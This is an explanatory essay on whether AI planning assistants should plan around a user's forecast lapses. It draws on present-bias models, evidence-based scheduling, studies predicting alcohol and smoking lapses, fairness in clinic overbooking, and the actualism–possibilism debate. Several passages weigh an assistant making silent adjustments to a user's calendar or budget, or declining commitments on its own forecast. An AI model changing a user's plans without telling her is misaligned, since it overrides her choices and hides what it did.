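# Whether AI planning assistants should plan around a user's predicted lapses

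## What it means to plan around a lapse

An AI planning assistant is a program that keeps a person's calendar, budget or commitments and can act on them by booking time, tracking spending or drafting an email to a client. After a few months, it also has a record of how often the person does what they planned, and they often do less. When the user announces a new plan, the assistant can take the plan as stated and hold them to it, or it can plan around a prediction that they will partly fail. Philosophers debate a closely related choice. Actualists think that what you ought to do now depends on what you would freely do later, while possibilists think you should do your part in the best course of action regardless. Behavioural economists study why people drop plans that they sincerely made.

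Dana, a freelance translator, has a job that needs ten hours. She tells her assistant that she will do it in two-hour sessions on five evenings and deliver on Friday. She also budgets $300 a month for restaurants. According to her records, she works on 60% of the evenings she plans to, and she spends an average of $420 a month on restaurants. The 60% is her follow-through rate, the share of planned actions that she carries out as planned.

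For the schedule, the assistant can enter the five evenings as Dana gave them and remind her of each one. Or it can assume that she will skip some, since at 60% she would complete about six of the ten hours, and book extra evenings or start the job earlier. For the budget, it can keep the $300 and flag the overspend when it happens, or budget $420 and take the extra $120 from elsewhere, probably her savings.

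The promise to the client is more awkward, because someone else depends on it. If the assistant drafts an email offering Friday, it helps Dana make a promise it predicts she will break. If it offers the following Tuesday, it gives up a faster delivery that Dana says she can manage, and she could lose the job. The assistant can't really avoid the choice, because the email needs a date.

### Intention, forecast, target and promise

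A "translate, 7 to 9 pm" entry in Dana's calendar can mean four different things, but most planning tools store all four the same way.

A user's intention is what she has decided to do. Her stated intention is what she tells the assistant she will do, and it may express a hope rather than a belief about what will happen.

The forecast is the assistant's evidence-based estimate of what Dana will actually do. It can be wrong, and she may know things about this week that her records don't contain.

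The target is the level or date the assistant asks the user to aim for, and it can differ from the forecast. An assistant could forecast that Dana will spend $420 on restaurants and still ask her to aim for $300, or for $360 as a step toward $300.

A promise is something Dana has told another person they can count on. The client has grounds to complain if she breaks her promise to deliver the translation on Friday, but not if she skips Wednesday's session and still delivers on time.

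Much of the conflict between planning on intentions and planning on forecasts goes away if the assistant keeps the two separate. It could keep five evenings as Dana's target but choose the client's date using its forecast of three. It could show her a $300 budget but use $420 when it checks whether she can cover the rent. A harder problem is that Dana might try less hard to work all five evenings once she knows that the real deadline allows for three. And if she disputes the forecast, it isn't obvious that the assistant should be allowed to use it to decide what she promises.

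### Lapses and misjudgements

A lapse is a failure to do something one intended to do and could have done. If Dana plans to finish a ten-hour job over five evenings and skips Wednesday's session to watch television, she has lapsed. If she works all five evenings but the job takes fourteen hours, she is also late, but because she misjudged the job. If she spends Wednesday in bed with a fever, she has neither lapsed nor misjudged the job.

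A lot of unfinished work doesn't count as a lapse, because the person couldn't have done it. In *I believe in AI. But my AI assistant gave me more work*, Schwartz (2026) describes opening a daily to-do list, built with an AI assistant's help, and finding 156 items. Nobody finishes a list like that, so leaving most of it undone isn't evidence of weak resolve. Schwartz's remedy was a list that reflects available capacity, with roughly 25 entries a day for the assistant to carry out.

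Bad time estimates and lapses need different remedies, and users will probably mind one remedy more than the other. Correcting a bad estimate of hours is a bit like a navigation app allowing for traffic. Correcting for lapses means predicting that users won't choose to do what they said they would. The assistant can't tell from a history of late deliveries which problem it is dealing with, but a log of which sessions Dana started is better evidence. Her 60% comes from such a log, so it doesn't measure how long jobs take, though it could still reflect evenings she lost to illness or a family emergency. This example assumes that she could have worked on nearly all the evenings she missed.

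The best-known misjudgement of this kind is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, even when similar tasks have run over before. The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross investigated it in a 1994 paper. Bohnen, Garbers and colleagues (2026) propose *seneca*, a conversational planner meant to counteract the fallacy by showing users the gap between what they expected to finish and what they finished. They plan to test whether people's estimates of task length and workload get more accurate over six weeks.

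### Present bias

For lapses proper, economists have a simple model called present bias: people give extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now, so they reverse their plans when the time comes. In the usual formula, a cost or benefit that falls today gets its full weight of 1, and one that falls k days ahead gets a weight of

β × δ^k, with β below 1.

δ represents ordinary impatience. It is at or slightly below 1 and reduces the value of an outcome a little more with each day of delay. β reduces the value of everything that isn't happening now by the same proportion, however long the delay, and this causes the lapses.

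Suppose an evening of translating costs Dana 10 units of effort and brings her 15 units of benefit the following week, with β at 0.6 and, for simplicity, δ at 1. When she plans Wednesday's session on Sunday, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so she discounts both. The effort weighs 6 and the benefit 9, and she sincerely plans to work. On Wednesday evening the effort is immediate and weighs the full 10, while the benefit still weighs 9. She skips the session, although nothing about the job has changed since Sunday.

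More generally, with δ at 1, Dana plans every session whose benefit exceeds its cost, then skips those whose benefit is less than the cost divided by β. With a cost of 10 and β at 0.6, she skips sessions worth between 10 and about 16.7. She doesn't skip a session worth 20, because 0.6 × 20 is 12, which is more than 10. Present bias therefore makes people skip the things that are worth doing by a modest margin, rather than everything they plan.

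The same model applies to restaurant meals, except that the pleasure comes first and the cost later. If a meal is worth 10 to Dana and the lost savings are worth 12, she weighs them at 6 and 7.2 when she sets her budget, because both are still in the future, and she plans to skip the meal. When a friend texts, the meal is immediate and counts for the full 10 against 7.2, so she goes. The model doesn't explain every lapse, since people also forget, but it does explain how someone can sincerely make a plan on Sunday and predictably break it on Wednesday.

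People also differ in how well they know their own bias. A naive person with a β of 0.6 expects it to be 1 next week, so they plan five evenings and are surprised every time they lapse. A sophisticated person knows they will still have the bias next week and plans for it, perhaps by asking a friend to check up on them. Plenty of people presumably fall in between.

A naive Dana would learn something from the assistant's 60% forecast, but a sophisticated Dana may have chosen $300 because she already knows that she overshoots. If so, an assistant that raises the budget to $420 to match her records would undo her correction, and she might spend $500.

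### What the assistant can do about a forecast lapse

Suppose the forecast is right, and Dana would skip about two of the five evenings if the assistant did nothing special. Its options are roughly these:

- Add slack, meaning extra time, money or allowance that absorbs lapses. It books eight evenings for a job that needs five, or keeps $120 free at the end of the month.
- Lower the target. It asks for three evenings a week and lets the job run into a second week, or raises the restaurant limit to $400.
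- Move the task, for instance to mornings, if Dana keeps those more reliably.
- Decline a commitment. It turns the job down, or tells the client that Friday won't work.
- Remove temptations. It blocks streaming sites on work evenings, or takes her saved card out of the food delivery app.
- Add a penalty. Dana agrees in advance to lose some money for each session she skips. In the example above, a loss that weighs just over 1 at the moment of skipping would be enough to get her to her desk.
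- Warn her. It tells her that she has kept 60% of her planned evenings and asks whether she still wants to offer Friday.
- Do nothing, and enter the plan as she gave it.

An assistant can assume the lapse will happen and limit the harm by adding slack, lowering the target or setting a later delivery date. It can also try to prevent the lapse by blocking a streaming site or adding a penalty, and if that works, the old forecast no longer applies. Any forecast depends somewhat on how the assistant responds to it. Dana's 60% comes from plans with no slack, and she might keep more or fewer evenings under a different kind of plan.

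The assistant can combine these, and it can do several of them without mentioning it. A silent adjustment is a change the assistant makes to a plan because of a forecast lapse, without telling the user. Adding slack is the easiest change to make silently, whereas a warning can't be silent.

### What personal assistants can do in late 2026

Coaches, bookkeepers and spouses have always had to decide, in some form, whether to plan around other people's lapses. Software mostly hasn't had to, because it lacked the information to predict lapses. Bohnen and colleagues point out that to-do apps store tasks as the user enters them and have no representation of the user's habits.

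OpenAI launched Dots, which it calls always-on agents, on September 29, 2026 with the announcement *Introducing dots*. According to the Japanese version of that page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), they can connect to over 4,000 apps and learn the user's preferences and ways of thinking. On December 2, OpenAI extended them to its Plus plan worldwide. The announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives examples of the "ongoing responsibilities" they can take on, such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that Plus costs $20 a month and that US subscribers can have a Dot pay for things but still approve every purchase. Users will soon be able to copy a Dot into an email thread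 and have it find a meeting time.

One of these agents, the journalist Casey Newton's Dot, has already turned down a radio show request for its user, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). It declined because the request clashed with Newton's schedule, not because it predicted that Newton wouldn't turn up.

Meta's agent, Muse, is closer to Dana's situation. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that develops a personalised plan for a goal, coordinates the user's time and resources, and remembers details the user mentioned only once. In one example, it adjusts a training plan as the rest of someone's life changes. The announcement doesn't specify whether skipping four runs in a row counts as such a change, which is roughly the question about Dana's evenings.

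AI assistants have also gained access to users' spending. When OpenAI previewed bank connections for ChatGPT in May 2026, the access was read-only, so the chatbot could analyse transactions but not move money (Quartz, 2026). By November, according to *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* (Chen, 2026), both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude offered to look into users' bank accounts. Read-only access is enough for an assistant to work out that Dana spends $420 and warn her about it, but to set $120 aside for her, it would need to be able to move money.

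Some scheduling agents already plan from history. In *Engineering an Agentic Scheduler*, Sze and Zhang describe one that extracts patterns from a martial arts programme's past training schedules and proposes new ones for a person to review. It learns when sessions usually take place, not whether anyone attends, but an assistant could learn attendance patterns from a personal calendar in much the same way.

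Dana's calendar shows which evenings she planned to work, and her messages and files give a fair idea of which ones she did. The restaurant figure comes from her purchases. Because the assistant has access to her email, it may be the one that gives the client a date. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) describes current products as monitoring a user's inbox, calendar and to-dos and working out what to nudge them about, so such a system already has to decide which of Dana's plans need attention.

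There is some evidence that users want their likely failures taken into account. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, interviewed 14 people who had each used ChatGPT to plan a long-term goal. The participants found the plans helpful for breaking goals into steps, but often generic or idealised, and they wanted a system that acknowledged that a plan might fail. The study was small, and the researchers had switched off ChatGPT's memory, so it could draw on little beyond what people told it in the session. An assistant with Dana's records could draw on more. Bohnen and colleagues propose a planner that stores behavioural patterns and uses them to ask the user questions, but they haven't yet evaluated the design. They list as an open problem what a planner should do when a user's expressed preferences clearly conflict with the needs it infers.

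The safeguards in current products only partly address this. Meta's Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, so Dana would see the message to her client before it went out. This approval step might not cover adding three extra evenings to her own calendar. Muse also shows users a full record of what it has done and plans to do, where Dana could find the extra evenings, but she would still need to know that the assistant added them because it expected her to skip some.

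## How an assistant forecasts lapses, and how often it is wrong

An assistant that adds evenings to Dana's calendar because it expects her to skip some must first work out how many to add. It estimates her follow-through rate by recording what she planned and what she did. Then it simulates the new plan at that rate to find the date or sum of money that would be enough at a chosen level of confidence, such as 90%.

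### Evidence-based scheduling

Software developers have had a version of this forecasting for almost twenty years. Joel Spolsky, a co-founder of the software company Fog Creek, described it in Joel on Software's *Evidence Based Scheduling* (2007), and the company built it into its project tracker, FogBugz. Developers split their work into tasks of at most 16 hours, estimate each task, and log how long it took. Spolsky calls the estimate divided by the actual time "velocity", so a developer who guesses 8 hours and takes 16 has a velocity of 0.5. In his account, most developers underestimate fairly consistently, with velocities that stay around, say, 0.6.

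To forecast a finishing date, the program divides the estimate for each remaining task by one of the developer's past velocities, picked at random. In Spolsky's example, tasks estimated at 4, 8, 2, 8 and 16 hours draw velocities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, so the total rises from 38 hours to 71.3. The program does this 100 times with fresh draws, converts the hours into calendar days, and counts how many of the simulations finish by each date. If 90 of them finish by June 3, then June 3 is the 90% date. The more a developer's velocities vary, the wider the range of dates.

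The forecast doesn't depend on why the work ran over. Spolsky imagines a programmer whose boss sometimes interrupts him for two hours to talk about marlin fishing. The programmer leaves the clock running, so a two-hour task is logged as four hours, and later simulations include such interruptions about as often as they really happen. Two hours of television would presumably have the same effect on the log. This is fine for someone who only wants a completion date, but an assistant that has to choose between adding slack and trying to prevent the lapse has to distinguish lapses from interruptions.

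Spolsky discards velocities more than about six months old, because people get better at estimating. He gives a new developer an invented history with a wide range of velocities until they have finished about six real tasks. He reports that the schedules were extremely reliable, but he gives no figures, and his company was selling the software.

### What assistants do now

A current assistant could run this calculation with a few lines of code. Research on calendar agents has looked more at whether they can learn what a user prefers. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a year of calendar clashes for each of ten invented users. In each round of the main test, the model chose one of five overlapping events and then got feedback. GPT-5 chose wrongly 35% of the time, against 80% for random guessing, and improved only slightly over the year. A model that was given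 a written store of inferred preferences and trained to use it had an average error rate 55% lower than the strongest alternative's. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better. But an assistant that has learned that Dana prefers client calls to networking events still hasn't learned whether she will turn up to either.

A system in medicine comes closer to an assistant that forecasts lapses. *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages*, a trial protocol, describes a model that uses people's location and a daily survey to estimate the chance that they will drink in the next 24 hours. An AI then uses the estimate to write support messages.

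### Dana's deadline and budget

Dana needs five two-hour sessions, and she has a 0.6 chance of working on any planned evening. We assume for now that the evenings are independent, so skipping one doesn't change her chance of skipping the next. She has exactly five evenings until Friday, and the chance that she works on all of them is 0.6^5, or about 0.08.

With n evenings available, the chance of at least five sessions is the sum, for every k from 5 to n, of

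C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k evenings out of n. If she can also work at weekends, each later delivery date adds one evening:

| Delivery date | Evenings available | Chance that she finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 5 | 8% |
| Monday | 8 | 59% |
| Tuesday | 9 | 73% |
| Wednesday | 10 | 83% |
| Thursday | 11 | 90% |

An assistant that planned around the average would book eight evenings, since 60% of eight is roughly five, and Dana would still be late about two times in five. Dana would miss even the following Tuesday, which seemed like the cautious date to offer the client, more than a quarter of the time.

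For the budget, suppose her monthly restaurant spending follows a bell curve with a mean of $420 and a standard deviation of $60. Then a budget of $300, which is two standard deviations below the mean, is enough in only about 2% of months, and a budget of $420 is enough in half. To cover 90% of months, the assistant has to add about 1.28 standard deviations to the mean, which gives about $497.

The right level of confidence depends on how much a lapse would matter, which the arithmetic can't determine. Dana could lose a client if a translation is late, which is a reason to want 90% or more, but going over the restaurant budget matters less as long as she can pay the rent.

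### What breaks the calculation

The weakest assumption is that lapses are independent. If Dana has a fever on Monday, she will probably miss Tuesday as well, and ordinary lapses may also come in runs. Suppose she has good spells, when she keeps 90% of her evenings, and equally common bad spells, when she keeps 30%. Her overall rate is still 60%. If each spell lasts for a whole job, her chance of making Friday rises from 8% to 30%, because she is quite likely to keep five evenings in a row during a good spell. But her chance of finishing within eleven evenings drops from 90% to 61%, and the assistant would have to allow 21 evenings to get back to 90%.

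The calculation also assumes that the job will take ten hours. An unfamiliar job, such as a patent when she usually translates brochures, might take fourteen. She would then need seven sessions, and the chance of fitting seven into eleven evenings is 53%. She might also find patents duller and skip more sessions, which the assistant couldn't predict from her record with brochures.

A short record also makes the estimate less certain. If the 60% comes from 12 evenings kept out of 20, Dana's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. At 40%, eleven evenings would be enough in fewer than half of cases. An assistant with a record this short should quote a wider range of dates, as Spolsky's method does for new developers by giving them an invented history. The rate could also change once the assistant plans around it, if Dana relaxes when she sees eleven evenings in her calendar.

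### How well researchers have predicted lapses

The most careful measurements come from addiction research, where a lapse is a single episode of drinking or smoking by someone who is trying to abstain. Researchers usually report the auROC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen period with a lapse than to a randomly chosen period without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

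In *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance*, Wyant, Fronk and colleagues (2026) followed 151 people in early recovery from alcohol use disorder for about three months. Four times a day, participants answered a short phone survey about things like cravings, stress and any drinking. The researchers trained models on data from some participants and tested them on data from others. The auROC was 0.91 for lapses in the next 24 hours and 0.85 for lapses in a 24-hour period two weeks away. It fell to 0.78 to 0.79 for a person's first lapse in the study, probably because earlier drinking was the models' most important predictor.

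I would be easy to read too much into 0.91.

Of the 151 participants, 67 reported no lapses, so part of the score reflects telling those people apart from frequent drinkers, which is easier than predicting when one person will lapse. In *Supervised machine learning to predict smoking lapses from Ecological Momentary Assessments*, Perski, Kale and colleagues (2024) surveyed 38 smokers hourly for the first ten days of an attempt to quit, and scored their model person by person. Their best survey-based model scored 0.899 when its training data included other answers from the same people. For people not in the training data, the median score was 0.639, and individual scores ranged from 0.524 to 0.994. Models built from one person's data did better, with a median of 0.855, but only 15 of the 38 smokers had enough data for one. Perski and colleagues add that a model of dieting lapses trained on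 group data had also done poorly for individuals.

The type of data also matters a lot. Dana's assistant has her calendar and messages, but it doesn't ask her four times a day how she feels. In *Evaluating cellular communication sensing for lapse risk prediction during early recovery*, Wyant, Yu and Curtin (2026) tried to predict next-day drinking from 144 people's call and text logs and what they said about their main contacts. The logs alone scored 0.59. Questionnaires from the start of the study scored 0.69, and adding the logs didn't improve the predictions.

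The share of a model's alarms that are false depends heavily on how common lapses are. In the alcohol study, just under 8% of the 24-hour periods contained one. Take an illustrative model that catches 80% of lapses and wrongly flags 20% of the other days, which is about what an auROC of 0.88 might mean in practice. In 1,000 days it would flag 62 of the 77 days with a lapse and 185 days without one, so three out of four alarms would be false. Dana skips 40% of her evenings, so only about 27% of the same model's alarms would be false for her. Wyant, Fronk and colleagues advise giving people information about their level of risk instead of sorting days into "lapse" and "no lapse", because the label could itself do harm. Their two-week model also tended to overstate the risk when it predicted a high one.

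Dana's 60% is much cruder than any of these models. It gives every evening the same risk, so it scores 0.5 at predicting which evenings she will skip. It can still produce a good delivery date, because the date depends only on how many evenings she keeps. Warning her on the right night requires the harder forecast of which evenings she will skip. Results from people recovering from addiction may not carry over to skipped translation sessions.

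### Whether the user would forecast better

An imperfect forecast could still be better than Dana's own. Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, surveyed 57 accounting students who had until April 2 to choose a company to analyse and email their choice to the instructor. In January, the students predicted on average that they would do this 22 days before the deadline and that their classmates would do it 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days before.

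Fedyk then ran a four-week experiment, which 198 people completed. The task was deliberately tedious: participants watched characters appear on a screen and pressed a key at every asterisk. They chose how many one-minute rounds to do for pay, sometimes for a later date and sometimes for right away. They chose about 30 rounds when the work was in the future and 26.5 when it was immediate. When asked to predict their own immediate choices, they foresaw almost none of this drop. For other people, they predicted a drop of about 1.4 rounds, less than half the actual drop.

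The published version of *Asymmetric Naïveté* expresses these results as β, the weight that people give to anything that isn't happening now. Participants' estimated β was 0.82, but their predictions implied 0.87 for others and 1.03 for themselves. On average, then, they were almost exactly as naive about themselves as the naive person in the economists' model.

This supports giving an outside forecast some weight against Dana's "I can manage Friday". But the students were guessing the average for their class, so it doesn't show that outsiders can predict a particular person. People also know things about themselves that help predict their behavior. In the alcohol study, participants' own ratings of how likely they were to drink in the coming week were the second most important predictor overall, although they mattered less than half as much for forecasts two weeks ahead. The best forecast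 of Dana's week probably combines her record with her answer to a direct question about that week.

### Who bears the errors

Medical clinics have planned around predicted lapses, or something close to them, for years. Patients often miss appointments, so clinics book two people into some slots. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied software that predicts each patient's risk of not showing up and puts those most likely to miss into the double-booked slots or the ones right after. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a no-show model for children's appointments that clinics can use for double booking. The model had an auROC of 0.90 for telehealth visits.

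Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, explain the mechanism with an example of five patients and four half-hour slots. The two patients predicted to be least likely to come share a slot, and the next least likely gets the slot after it. If both patients in the shared slot come, one of them waits half an hour, and the third patient is then delayed too. Of the two patients most likely to come, one never waits, and the other waits only if all three of the less likely patients come.

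At the clinic that Samorani and colleagues studied, Black patients had a higher no-show rate than other patients, and standard scheduling methods made them wait about 30% longer. This can happen even when the predictions are accurate. A double-booked patient who stays home doesn't wait, so the extra waiting falls entirely on patients who were predicted to miss their appointments but came anyway.

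Shanklin and colleagues compare four remedies by the gap in waiting times that remains and by how much worse the schedule gets for the clinic:

| Remedy | Remaining gap in waiting time | Loss in schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Give every patient the same predicted risk | None | 14% |
| Leave out postcode, marital status, employment and similar data | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise waiting for the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
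| Minimise waiting for the racial group expected to wait longest | Not significant | 1% |

The last remedy, proposed by Samorani and colleagues, keeps the predictions and changes how the scheduler uses them. An assistant can do something similar for Dana by keeping an accurate forecast but choosing a plan that disadvantages her less when she does better than predicted.

The second remedy leaves a gap because a patient's past no-shows still correlate with race. Shanklin and colleagues connect missed appointments with low income. Any planning assistant that relies on personal history could have the same problem. Someone whose employer changes their shifts at short notice will miss many planned evenings that they couldn't have kept, and their log will look the same as Dana's.

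The assistant also has to fill in a new user's missing history with other people's data, and the resulting forecasts may be worse for some groups than for others. In the alcohol study, the auROC was about 0.13 lower for participants who were Hispanic or not White than for non-Hispanic White participants, although the first group had only 20 people. It was also lower for women than for men, by 0.04 in next-day forecasts and by 0.10 in forecasts two weeks ahead.

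If the assistant overestimates how much Dana will get done, she delivers the translation late and loses some of the client's trust. If it underestimates her, she offers Thursday when she could have managed Friday, and may lose the job to someone faster. The second error is harder to notice because nobody finds out whether she would have finished by Friday.

### When the user has changed and the record hasn't

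Suppose Dana cancels her streaming subscriptions, starts working at a library, and now keeps 90% of her planned evenings. At that rate, she has an 89% chance of finishing the job in six evenings. If she plans five evenings a week and the assistant averages over the past six months, its estimate of the rate rises from 60% to only 65% after four weeks. It would still need to schedule ten evenings to be 90% confident that she would finish. After three months, its estimate would be 75%.

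A shorter memory would catch up faster but would also react to luck. At her old rate, Dana would have a perfect five-evening week about one week in thirteen, so one such week is weak evidence of change. The chance of her keeping at least 18 evenings out of 20 at that rate is only about 0.4%, so a month that good is strong evidence that something has changed, provided that her evenings are independent. If she has always had good and bad spells, the month may just be a good spell.

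In *Idiographic Lapse Prediction With State Space Modeling*, Pulick, Curtin and Mintz (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 148 people in the same alcohol research project, using only a recent stretch of each person's daily surveys. With 30 days or more of data, the personal models beat models trained on the whole group, but with 15 days they did worse than the group models at predicting lapses over the next three or seven days. If planning works at all similarly, an assistant could start giving a reformed user real credit after about a month, without waiting for six months of old evenings to drop out of the average.

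Dana could also tell the assistant that she has changed. Fedyk's results are a reason not to accept this on her word alone, since people who haven't changed also expect to do better next time. The cancelled subscriptions and the library are better evidence than another promise, because they change the conditions in which she used to lapse. An assistant could respond to them as it should to an unfamiliar kind of job, by widening its range of dates and giving the old record less weight.

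The assistant also needs chances to see how the user performs now. If it turns down every job with a tight deadline, it won't learn whether she can meet one. It could instead let her take a tight deadline when missing it would do little harm, such as on a short job for a client who doesn't mind a day's delay, and use the result to update the forecast.

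## The case for planning on what the user will probably do

Once the assistant has a reasonable forecast, the simplest policy is to plan on it. Whether Dana will work on Wednesday affects her delivery date just as much as the length of the text does, and a plan that leaves it out will probably fail. Her 60% can change with the plan, so on the strongest version of this view, the assistant estimates what she would do under each plan open to her, including plans with a penalty or a blocked streaming site, and recommends the one with the best expected result.

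### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about someone in much the same position as Dana. Holly Smith published the original case in 1978, under the name Holly Goldman, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published a well-known version in 1986. In their version, which Baker discusses in *Knowing Yourself* (2012), Professor Procrastinate gets an invitation to review a friend's new book. The friend thinks clearly but writes badly, and the professor would bring out contributions that other reviewers would miss. But he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it. From best to worst, he could:

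1. accept, and write the review;
2. decline, and leave the book to a less perceptive reviewer;
3. accept, and never write it, so that the book gets no review at all.

His procrastination is a vice and not a compulsion, so he could write the review, and failing to write it would be a lapse. Dana's email to her client has the same structure. It would be best to offer Friday and deliver then, second best to offer the following Thursday, and worst to offer Friday and miss the deadline.

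Actualists think the professor should decline, and possibilists think he should accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives standard definitions, which come to this in plainer words:

- **Actualism:** you ought to do something if and only if you can do it, and what would happen if you did it is better than what would happen if you did anything else instead.
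- **Possibilism:** you ought to do something if and only if you can do it, and it is part of the best series of acts that you can perform over the rest of your life.

Both sides agree that the professor can write the review but won't. They disagree about whether "accept and write" is a relevant option when his only decision today is how to answer the invitation.

Possibilists argue that he ought to accept because accepting is part of the best course, which is within his power. Their view also fits an attractive rule of logic, that if you ought to do both A and B, then you ought to do A. So if he ought to accept and write, he ought to accept. Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, reject the rule. They think that what someone ought to do depends on which options we are comparing. He ought to decline if we compare only accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write if we compare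 whole courses of action. He can't do both, but they point out that he can still avoid doing anything wrong by accepting and writing. Accepting would then lead to a review, so he would no longer have a duty to decline.

Actualists argue that possibilism can require people to do things they foresee will end in disaster. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman describe Alice, whose former partner has invited her to his wedding. She could go and stay sober, but in one version of the case she would drink, drive home and kill three pedestrians, whatever she resolved beforehand. Possibilists still have to say that she ought to accept the invitation.

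Possibilists usually reply that people also have conditional obligations. The professor ought to accept and write, but given that he won't write, he ought to decline. That may be a good defence of possibilism as a theory of duty, but it gives an assistant little reason to ignore its forecast, because the assistant has to draft an email under the condition that he won't write.

Actualism also matches how people plan when only their own interests are at stake. The philosopher Christopher Woodard imagines someone who would benefit from a trip but is afraid of flying and wouldn't board the plane. It is hard to believe he should buy the ticket anyway. In Baker's example, someone who often overeats shouldn't keep junk food at home, even if keeping it and resisting it would be better, say because friends would visit more often.

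Philosophers call it hedging when someone chooses a second-best course because they expect not to follow through on the best one. White, Hieronymi, and Schwenkler and Bierson have all examined when hedging is justified.

The professor is certain to fail, but the argument also works with probabilities. Dana has an 8% chance of finishing by Friday if she plans five evenings. Suppose offering Friday and delivering is worth 10 to her, offering the following Thursday and delivering is worth 6, and missing either date is worth nothing. Offering Friday has an expected value of 0.08 × 10, or 0.8. Offering Thursday, which she has a 90% chance of meeting, has an expected value of 5.4. Friday would become the better offer only if she kept slightly more than 90% of her planned evenings. An assistant that plans on the forecast should therefore often recommend the earlier date to a reliable user.

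### What an adviser should recommend

The case for using the forecast is stronger for an assistant than for the professor, because the professor is deciding for himself while the assistant is advising or acting for someone else.

One family of theories holds that you should do whatever a perfect person would do in your situation. Baker describes an objection that Michael Smith made in 1995, using a case from Gary Watson. A player has just lost a match and is furious. A perfect person would shake the winner's hand, but this player will hit his opponent if he gets close, so Smith thinks he should obviously stay away. On Smith's own view, you have reason to do what a fully rational version of you would advise given your actual traits, including your temper, and not simply what that version would do.

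An assistant that enters five evenings in Dana's calendar and offers Friday is planning for a translator with perfect discipline. On Smith's view, it should base its plan on the advice a perfectly disciplined translator would give someone who keeps three evenings out of five.

Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, compares two advisers who have the same values but disagree because one ignores some of the available information. It seems clear that you should listen to the other one. Fullhart treats information about your own later choices like any other information.

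One of Fullhart's examples is a teenager whose parents promise a car in return for 1,000 chores over the summer, with nothing for 999. The teenager would rather do all the chores and get the car than do none, but hates chores and will face constant temptation. Fullhart thinks the teenager should go tubing on the lake instead of starting. A long plan that brings no reward until the end can be a poor choice even for a very reliable person. If the chores are independent, someone who does each one with a probability of 99.9% has only a 37% chance of finishing all 1,000, and at 99% the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

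Possibilists can accept a lot of this. The possibilist philosopher Fred Feldman thinks advisers, like everyone else, should do the best they can. If the professor won't write the review whatever his adviser says, the best the adviser can do is get him to decline. Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right. So an assistant could recommend Thursday to Dana even if possibilism is true and she ought to offer Friday.

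However, Feldman's adviser says something false, because the professor ought to accept. People may tolerate a false statement in an emergency, but they probably won't want one from software they consult every day. The assistant can avoid this by including its forecast in the advice, as in "If this week goes like most of your weeks, you should offer Thursday," which possibilists and actualists can both accept.

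Feldman's argument also depends on the advice making no difference to whether the professor writes the review, but an assistant's advice often will. If Dana would work harder after hearing "I think you can make Friday", or after agreeing to a penalty, the assistant has to compare what she would do after each thing it might say. Critics of actualism also think something is wrong with treating your own future choices as facts to work around, and Marušić argues that people can sometimes reasonably resolve to do what the evidence suggests they won't. Baker also finds this objection appealing, but notes that we predict our friends' and spouses' choices all the time without thinking of them as any less free.

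### A form that gets harder every day

Economists have a different argument for using the forecast that doesn't depend on any theory of duty. A person with present bias can end up with a result they would reject, simply because they mispredict what they will do tomorrow.

Suppose Dana has to file a tax form within four days. Filing takes 10 units of effort on day one, 12 on day two, 15 on day three and 22 on day four, because the records get harder to find and the helpline gets busier. Her β is 0.5 and δ is 1, so effort on any later day feels half as large as it is.

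If she is naive, she assumes that she will stick to her plan, so each day she compares doing the form now with doing it on the least burdensome later day. On day one, the burden of doing it is 10, while the prospect of doing it the next day feels like 6, so she puts it off. On day two the figures are 12 and 7.5, and on day three they are 15 and 11. She delays each time, intending to do it the next day, and finally does it on day four, when the burden is 22.

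If she is sophisticated, she works backwards from the last day:

| Day | Effort if she acts now | What she expects if she waits | How that feels now | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 15 | 22 on day four | 11 | Waits |
| Two | 12 | 22 on day four, because she would also wait on day three | 11 | Waits |
| One | 10 | 22 on day four, because she would also wait on days two and three | 11 | Files the form |

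On day one she sees that if she doesn't file the form today, she will file it on day four rather than tomorrow. Filing takes 10 units of effort today and 22 on day four, and since 10 is less than half of 22, she files today. Her β is the same as before, and she saves 12 units of effort only because she predicts her own behaviour correctly.

An assistant can supply that prediction by telling a naive Dana on day one that, going by her record, she will file the form on day four if she doesn't do it today. If she believes it, she will act like the sophisticated Dana, without needing more willpower or being forced or tricked. An assistant that accepted her plan to file on day two and moved the form to that day would be helping her towards the worst result.

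A forecast that would have been enough on Monday won't change Dana's choice on Tuesday. By then, Dana prefers to wait even with full knowledge of what will happen, because 12 is more than 11. The assistant would need something stronger, such as a penalty that weighs just over 1.

The remedy also has to suit the user. Suppose the assistant could make day three the final deadline. A naive Dana would still delay twice, but she would face 15 units instead of 22. A sophisticated Dana would do worse than before. On day one, she would know that waiting leads to 15 units on day three, which feels like 7.5, so she would wait and face 15 instead of 10. Before, the prospect of a terrible day four made her act. Adding the earlier deadline to the accurate warning would therefore produce a worse result than the warning alone.

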